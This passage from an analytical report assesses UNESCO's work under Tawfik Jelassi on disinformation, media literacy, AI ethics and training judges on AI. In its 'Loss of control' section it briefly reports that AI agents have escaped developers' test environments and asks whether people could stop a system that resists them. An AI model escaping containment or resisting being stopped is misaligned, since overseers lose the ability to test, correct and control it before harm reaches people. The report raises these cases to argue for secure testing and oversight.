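The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to find the right article and repeat its answer. This is useful when an old falsehood circulates again, but not for a new one that PolitiFact has yet to write about. The models tested are also well behind today's best, so the low scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

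Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI fact-checking on live posts on X. X's Community Notes feature lets users write short corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

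Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes more helpful on average, though its lead was smaller on the right. A smaller share of its notes reached the public, 13 per cent against 18 per cent, at least partly because they came later and so collected fewer ratings. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. A high rating does not prove that a note is accurate, and the AI had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the area where Jelassi would most want help.

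His argument wrongly treats opacity as a reason for distrust. People can judge an opaque system by its results, as they do with a human fact-checker whose mind they cannot read. UNESCO took a similar view in paragraph 103 of the Guidelines, where it asks platforms to commission regular outside audits of their automated tools' accuracy and bias, where appropriate, and to publish the results. It does not ask them to stop using the tools until these become transparent. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) explains that on X, human contributors still decide which notes the public sees, including those that AI wrote.

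### Media literacy in schools and cities

Jelassi prefers prevention to correction, which he argued in Brazil comes too late. He cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he said proved that lies travel up to ten times faster than the truth. He was probably thinking of *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), in which Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had rated. Falsehoods reached 1,500 people about six times as fast as true stories, and the tenfold figure comes from a narrower comparison of long chains of reposts. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to people, not bots. This finding supports teaching people to pause before they share, although the data end in 2017, well before generative AI was in wide use.

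In spring 2025 Jelassi said that UNESCO was working with over 35 countries to put media and information literacy into national curricula, so that pupils learn to question sources. UNESCO also promotes "media and information literate cities", which display the message "Think critically, click wisely" in public places. He described this work as a long-term effort and hoped that its benefits would soon become visible. The number of countries is his own claim, and working with a ministry does not by itself change what happens in a classroom.

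Jelassi told a UN meeting in July 2025 that banning ChatGPT from the classroom was "a losing bet", according to Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C7 E-learning* (2025). He said teachers should lead discussions instead of dictating definitions, because for definitions the system is "better than us, more updated, more thorough". This is in tension with his comment to VUB a few months earlier that AI is too opaque for fact-checking. If it is, pupils should check its definitions too, and a good literacy course would teach them how.

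There is good evidence that such teaching can work. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, describes a trial with about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. The researchers worked with a state agency to give one group a four-month course on health misinformation. Those children became better at telling true information from false, and the improvement was still there four months later. It extended to political stories, which the course had not covered, and to the children's parents.

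Quick advice does less than four months of lessons. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested Facebook's short tips for spotting false news. The tips helped Americans and well-educated Indians but had no measurable effect in a mostly rural Indian sample. They also made people somewhat more doubtful of genuine headlines, though less so than of false ones. A slogan in a public square is more like these tips than like months of lessons, so UNESCO's curriculum work looks much more promising than its literate cities. Neither trial tested whether people can resist a chatbot that argues back.

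### Courses for online creators

Jelassi told VUB that some influencers have 50 or 60 million followers, that most have no training in journalism, and that some have never heard of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. UNESCO has publicised the finding that 62 per cent of "news influencers" do not check that content is accurate before they share it. The figure comes from its 2024 survey *Behind the Screens*, which covered 500 creators in 45 countries. The survey itself found only that 62 per cent did not check facts rigorously and systematically, so some of them may have done some checking. The sample averaged 11 creators per country, which is too few to show where the problem is worst.

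UNESCO began offering online courses to creators in autumn 2024, and Jelassi said 10,000 people had signed up by the following spring. The idea is sensible because one careful creator with a million followers may prevent more false beliefs than many school lessons. But enrolling is easy, and he did not say how many people finished, how large their audiences were or whether they checked facts more often afterwards. The creators who profit most from false stories also have little reason to sign up.

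### Who carries the burden?

Jelassi said in Brazil that primary responsibility for disinformation lies with the platforms, although literacy programmes can be criticised for placing it on users. Paragraphs 74 to 84 of the Guidelines give duties to companies as well as governments. Under these paragraphs, governments should promote literacy, especially among vulnerable groups, and run campaigns on children's rights online. Platforms should publish a literacy strategy, fund it adequately and explain to users how they rank, recommend and flag posts. They should also train their own product teams and have both internal and independent evaluators check the results.

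In paragraph 76, UNESCO usefully warns that programmes concerned only with protection may lead to excessive restrictions on the use of platforms. But in the same paragraph it asks that programmes teach users to identify content that states could lawfully restrict under human rights law. Users would then have to apply the three-part test, on which trained judges disagree. It is far more realistic to teach them to ask a source for its evidence.

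The persuasion experiments show why users cannot do most of the work of catching false claims. Users will not look up 37 claims during a 15-minute conversation, and the participants could barely tell which ones were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy the AI. The Guidelines were written for platforms that distribute other people's posts, and their literacy paragraphs place no duty on a company whose chatbot produces the false claim itself. The duties they do place on platforms are voluntary, and a company will usually find it cheaper to pay for a literacy campaign than to change a ranking system that earns it money.

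## AI ethics, regulation and the training of judges

States agreed to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) a year before ChatGPT came out but, unlike the literacy paragraphs of the Guidelines, it covers companies whose chatbots produce false claims. Under paragraph 113, governments should ensure that companies respect free expression and access to information when they use AI to generate content, as well as when they use it to moderate or rank posts. Under paragraph 68, governments should make someone accountable for what an AI system produces, if necessary through new rules on liability.

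### Values, principles and policy areas

The Recommendation applies to the whole life of an AI system, from research to shutdown. It sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles, including proportionality, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, make these values more specific. The longest part covers 11 policy areas, including data, gender, education, health and labour, and lists what governments should do in each. Paragraph 11 states that the values and principles may conflict, and leaves it to governments and others to weigh them case by case.

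Much of this is too general to settle a dispute, but a few passages are precise. Under paragraph 26, nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating citizens on their behaviour. Under paragraph 68, states should not give AI systems legal personality, so a company could not pass the blame to its own software. Paragraph 127 would let people easily find out whether they are dealing with an AI system, refuse to deal with one and ask for a human instead.

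Under paragraphs 35 and 36, on human oversight, it should be possible to trace ethical and legal responsibility for every stage of an AI system's life to a person or an existing legal entity. People may let AI make decisions in limited contexts, but they stay responsible for the results, and "as a rule" they should not leave decisions about life and death to it. The phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions, but the text names none. Someone can also be responsible for a system without being able to control it. For example, a hospital can be legally answerable for a diagnostic system whose mistakes none of its doctors can spot.

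Paragraphs 112 to 115 cover communication and information, Jelassi's own field. Under them, governments should use AI to widen access to information, teach people how recommendation systems affect them, and help the media to report on AI. They should also ensure that online companies are open about their systems, tell users why a post was removed and let them appeal. Paragraph 113 mentions regulation as one way to do this. UNESCO had a somewhat stronger mandate for the Guidelines than the Windhoek+30 principles alone would have given it, because its member states had already approved notice and appeals as well as transparency.

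### Assessing countries and systems

The member states also asked UNESCO for two tools, which it launched on 13 December 2022. The Readiness Assessment covers a country's laws, regulators, schools, research, economy and infrastructure. The Ethical Impact Assessment covers the harm a single AI system might do to people's rights, their work or the environment, and ways to prevent it. Under paragraph 51, developers should test any system that may threaten human rights, in real-world conditions if needed, before they put it on the market. Paragraph 53 adds outside review and, where appropriate, publication.

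Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy software that detects fraud. The Readiness Assessment would show whether the country has a data protection law and officials who can question the supplier. The Ethical Impact Assessment would cover whether this software wrongly flags migrants more often than other claimants, and how they could challenge the result.

In his 2024 interview with the G20, Jelassi described the readiness assessment as a "toolbox" for putting the Recommendation into practice and said UNESCO was supporting more than 60 countries. He dated the Recommendation to 2018, but it was adopted in 2021. UNESCO's Eunsong Kim later gave a more detailed count, reported by The Mainstream: ten countries had completed their reports and 72 others, including India, were still working on theirs. UNESCO and the Indian government published India's report in February 2026 after consulting more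 than 600 stakeholders, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). That brings the number of completed reports to at least 11.

Most of the countries that had started were far from finished more than two years after the launch. Even a finished report is only a diagnosis, which a government can ignore. Jelassi's argument depends more on the other tool, because he wanted systems checked before release. The number of countries assessed doesn't show how many systems anyone has checked.

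### Ethical by design

Jelassi spoke on a UNESCO-sponsored panel at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, about two weeks before his successor was due to take over. He argued that developers who think about ethics at the design stage build systems that people trust more. Because people use what they trust, he said, these systems spread further, and so ethics helps innovation. Under this approach, which UNESCO calls "ethical by design", developers carry out checks at the start instead of looking for bias in the data after someone has noticed harm. Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026) contains a machine-made transcript of the panel, so his exact words are less certain than his meaning.

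Paula Goldman, who oversees ethical use at the software company Salesforce, gave him some support. She said her customers all want to know how to tell when an AI system has gone wrong and what to do about it, and will not use it widely until they trust it. Salesforce has an interest in saying so, but the point is plausible for business customers, who can demand evidence before they pay. She added that a voice system has to understand different accents, including those of deaf speakers, and that designing for more people makes it more accurate.

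The argument is much less convincing for products that people use for free. Jelassi himself said that social media platforms spread hatred and lies, and billions of people still use them. The argument also doesn't work when the buyer and the victim are different people. The welfare ministry may be happy with software that saves it money, but the migrants whom the software wrongly accuses have no say in whether the ministry renews the contract. Jelassi seemed to know this, since he said later in the panel that some companies would put profit before social benefit unless UNESCO and others raised awareness and trained policymakers.

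Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, said that people will never all share the same ethical values, so somebody will always use technology badly. She still wanted checks at every stage of development, followed by a trial in a controlled setting. But a developer with bad intentions will not carry out voluntary checks, even if UNESCO recommends them early in development.

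### Innovation against regulation

Jelassi saw the real conflict as between innovation and regulation. He said that creative people need free minds and that nobody should restrict them. He recalled that when he chaired a telecoms operator, regulation was paramount because of customers' private data, but he did not want it to hinder innovation.

This is hard to reconcile with his campaign for platform rules. In spring 2025 he had told VUB that every country should have regulations for digital platforms. He could reply that he objects only to bad regulation, and the telecoms example suggests that he does. But in that case only bad rules conflict with innovation, and the important question is how to identify them. He offered no test for this in India. The Guidelines contain the beginnings of one, because they direct regulators to focus on a company's processes rather than individual posts. Similarly,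 a law that requires a safety test before release does not prescribe what engineers build, although the cost of testing will burden a start-up more than Google.

The Recommendation gives his contrast little support either. In the preamble, the member states wrote that dealing with ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation", and in paragraph 56 they warned against burdening small firms with certification. But they also called for a regulatory framework for impact assessments, for strong enforcement when AI causes harm, and for liability, so ethical design as they agreed on it was partly a matter of law. The panel's moderator, who came from the UNESCO sector that leads on the Recommendation, was less worried about regulation than Jelassi. She said she knew of no study proving that regulation had made the pharmaceutical industry less innovative, though she admitted there might be one she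 didn't know about.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, then argued against waiting to regulate AI. He said even Europe had let social media spread without regulation. Governments are now discussing age limits, misinformation and labels for deepfakes, but some of the consequences can no longer be undone. He preferred the approach of the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. The act sets requirements for data quality, cybersecurity and human control when AI is used in health care, the courts and the management of workers. It bans a few uses, such as predictive policing and software that infers people's emotions at work or in school.

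Benifei agreed with Jelassi that trust helps adoption and that checks should come early, but differed on what should make companies carry them out. His example is weakened by its reliance on hindsight. A law on social media passed in 2006 might well have missed the recommendation systems that later caused so much trouble, and a bad law can be hard to repeal. One answer, suggested on the same panel by Virginia Dignum, who directs an AI policy centre at Umeå University in Sweden, is to treat regulation as something people build, try out, evaluate and change. Paragraph 69 of the Recommendation similarly proposes that governments test new rules on a small scale before adopting them.

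Benifei has the better argument when harm is irreversible, because a company that skips a voluntary check loses nothing before the harm occurs and sometimes loses nothing afterward.

### Is technology neutral?

Jelassi told the same panel that technology is neutral and that its effects depend on what people do with it. Dignum disagreed on stage, saying that all technology contains its makers' choices and data. She had argued earlier that AI would look quite different if its developers had started from the African idea of Ubuntu, in which a person exists through a community, instead of from a Western tradition that centres on individual thought.

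Less than a year earlier, Jelassi had taken the same position as her. He told VUB that "an algorithm is not neutral" and that he distrusted AI fact-checking because of its biases.

The two statements are compatible if one is about AI in general and the other is about particular algorithms. AI in general can help cure cancer or help fight a war, and nothing about the technology determines which. But a particular algorithm, trained on particular data, favours some people over others whatever its user intends. Jelassi probably meant something like this, since he went on to talk about AI as a force for good or for harm.

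But the claim that AI is neutral is then close to trivial, and it points policy in the wrong direction, so Jelassi's 2025 statement is preferable. If harm came only from how people used AI, designers would have nothing to correct and governments could concentrate on misuse. But if Goldman's voice system cannot understand a deaf customer, it shuts that customer out even though everyone involved means well. Jelassi's call for ethical design makes sense only if design choices matter in themselves, and he had mentioned biased data sets earlier in the same discussion. The Recommendation also supports Dignum's view, since its preamble refers to biases that AI technologies "can embed and exacerbate".

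### Loss of control

Benifei also spoke about two dangers that no country can handle alone, military AI and the possibility that humans lose control of very powerful models. He called the debate about losing control controversial but would not dismiss the renowned scientists who think the lack of global rules puts people in serious danger. He ended by saying he hoped governments would soon take up the use of AI for peace.

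The moderator then asked Jelassi what it means to put people at the centre and what part information plays in that. He picked up the phrase "AI for peace", recalled UNESCO's founding mission, and described a village in southern Africa that had no radio, telephone or internet until UNESCO helped to set up a community station. Mobile operators then added their own equipment to the station's tower, and UNESCO introduced flood warnings. Jelassi did not mention loss of control over AI, but the question hardly invited him to and the subject lay outside his sector, so his silence is poor evidence of what he thinks. He had come closest when he told VUB that AI learns without human intervention, and drew conclusions from that about bias and disinformation.

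The Recommendation has a similar gap. Under paragraph 36, humans decide whether to hand over control in limited contexts, which assumes that they can take it back. Paragraph 64 is more useful because it calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety", which could include tests of whether people can stop a system that resists them.

Events in 2026 have made this more urgent. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have escaped from their developers' test environments. Jelassi wanted developers to find problems before release, but an agent that escapes during a test can do harm before its release. Developers would need secure test environments as well as good tests, and outsiders would need some way to check both. Yang (2026) reported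 in *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, told the forum that September that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI.

### Training judges

Jelassi was closer to UNESCO's work with judges, which began as training on free expression. Courts are a promising place to put the Recommendation into practice, because a judge who understands how an AI system works can protect people without waiting for parliament to pass a new law. UNESCO's Prateek Sibal explained at a May 2024 session, recorded in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024), that most countries have no law that governs AI directly, but judges can already apply human rights law to a biased or discriminatory system. Paragraph 63 of the Recommendation asks states to build up judges' knowledge of such systems and to keep human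 oversight when judges use AI themselves.

At the same session, Jelassi said that over 11 or 12 years UNESCO had trained 36,000 judges and prosecutors in 160 countries on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists. His aim was an "enabling ecosystem" for the media, and UNESCO had begun to train police officers and members of parliament too, because journalists may also have to deal with them.

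The number trained in AI is much smaller. Jelassi said that close to 6,000 people took part in the first run of UNESCO's online course on AI and the rule of law. European Training Platform's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* says the course "reached" over 5,900 people in 142 countries, which may include people who never finished. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence Launch Special Journal Issue* gives a later count for the whole AI programme of more than 11,000 people trained since 2022. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) gives the 36,000 figure without saying what the training covered, so a reader would naturally assume that it was AI.

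The course opened in 2022 in seven languages. It covered AI in the courts and its effects on the rule of law, but UNESCO (2022) stated that it did not cover AI's impact on substantive law, which defines people's rights and duties. Questions such as whether a chatbot's maker is liable for a defamatory answer would therefore fall outside the course.

UNESCO followed it in 2023 with a Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law, written for judges, prosecutors, public lawyers and the schools that train them. In an earlier survey of 32 African countries, 90 per cent had asked for help in preparing their judiciary for AI, according to GCED Clearinghouse. UNESCO also uses the toolkit in small workshops. Practice Source's *Judicial Professionals from the Arab Region Trained on Artificial Intelligence* describes one held in Doha in December 2024 for 34 judges and prosecutors from ten Arab countries.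 Four days with a teacher probably help a judge more than an online course, but workshops of 34 people will not reach all the world's courts.

### How judicial staff use AI

In late 2023 UNESCO surveyed judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff about their use of AI. It received answers from 563 people (International Association of Women Judges, *AI and Gender in the Judicial System*) in 96 countries (ITU, *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*). Of these, 44 per cent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training (UNESCO, 2024). In Digital Watch's *Judiciary engagement*, a UNESCO representative puts the share trained in AI at 4 per cent, which probably excludes those who had received only guidelines.

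The survey had fewer than six respondents per country, so it cannot show where the need is greatest. The women judges' association also criticised it for not comparing men and women. Still, the gap between 44 per cent and 9 per cent is too wide for the small sample to explain.

Among respondents who used AI tools, 71 per cent relied on free versions and only 16 per cent had access through their employer. They used chatbots mainly to search for laws and past cases. This is risky because a chatbot can invent a case that sounds real, and American lawyers had already cited such cases in court. Most respondents knew about problems with accuracy, privacy and bias. This counts against Jelassi's view that trust leads to use, since people whose job is to weigh evidence had taken up tools they knew to be unreliable.

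They did report taking some care. The Stimson Center's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* notes that 55 per cent worked AI output into their documents, usually after editing it, and that only 6 per cent used it without checking. But these figures are self-reported, and few judges would want to admit to using AI output unchecked.

### Guidelines for courts

By the summer of 2024, Brazil's government was already using ChatGPT to analyse lawsuits and India's Supreme Court was using AI to translate documents, according to Fortune (2024). UNESCO published draft guidelines on the use of AI in courts for consultation that August and launched the final version in London on 4 December 2025. The guidelines contain 15 principles, with advice for court administrations and for individual judges. UNESCO intends them as a benchmark for national rules.

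Human oversight is central to them, but it is hard to achieve in a courtroom. Adil Magid, an Egyptian judge, pointed out at a UN meeting that in civil law systems a criminal conviction must rest on the judge's personal belief in the defendant's guilt. A judge who glances at an AI draft and signs it remains responsible for the verdict under the Recommendation, but may never have formed the belief that the law requires. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has also warned against uncritical use of AI in courts. According to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*, she considers access to a human judge essential.

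There is no evidence yet that any of this has changed what judges do. African judicial training schools have promised to adapt UNESCO's materials for their national courses, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and African network advance AI in justice*, which could spread the materials far more widely than workshops can. In June 2026, after Jelassi had left, UNESCO and the University of Oxford launched an online course that is free for up to 100,000 judges and judicial staff in 100 countries, according to Exeter College (2026). To learn whether the teaching works, UNESCO could ask judges who take the course how they check AI output before they start and again a year later. A better test would be to give them a draft judgment that cites an invented case and count how many notice.
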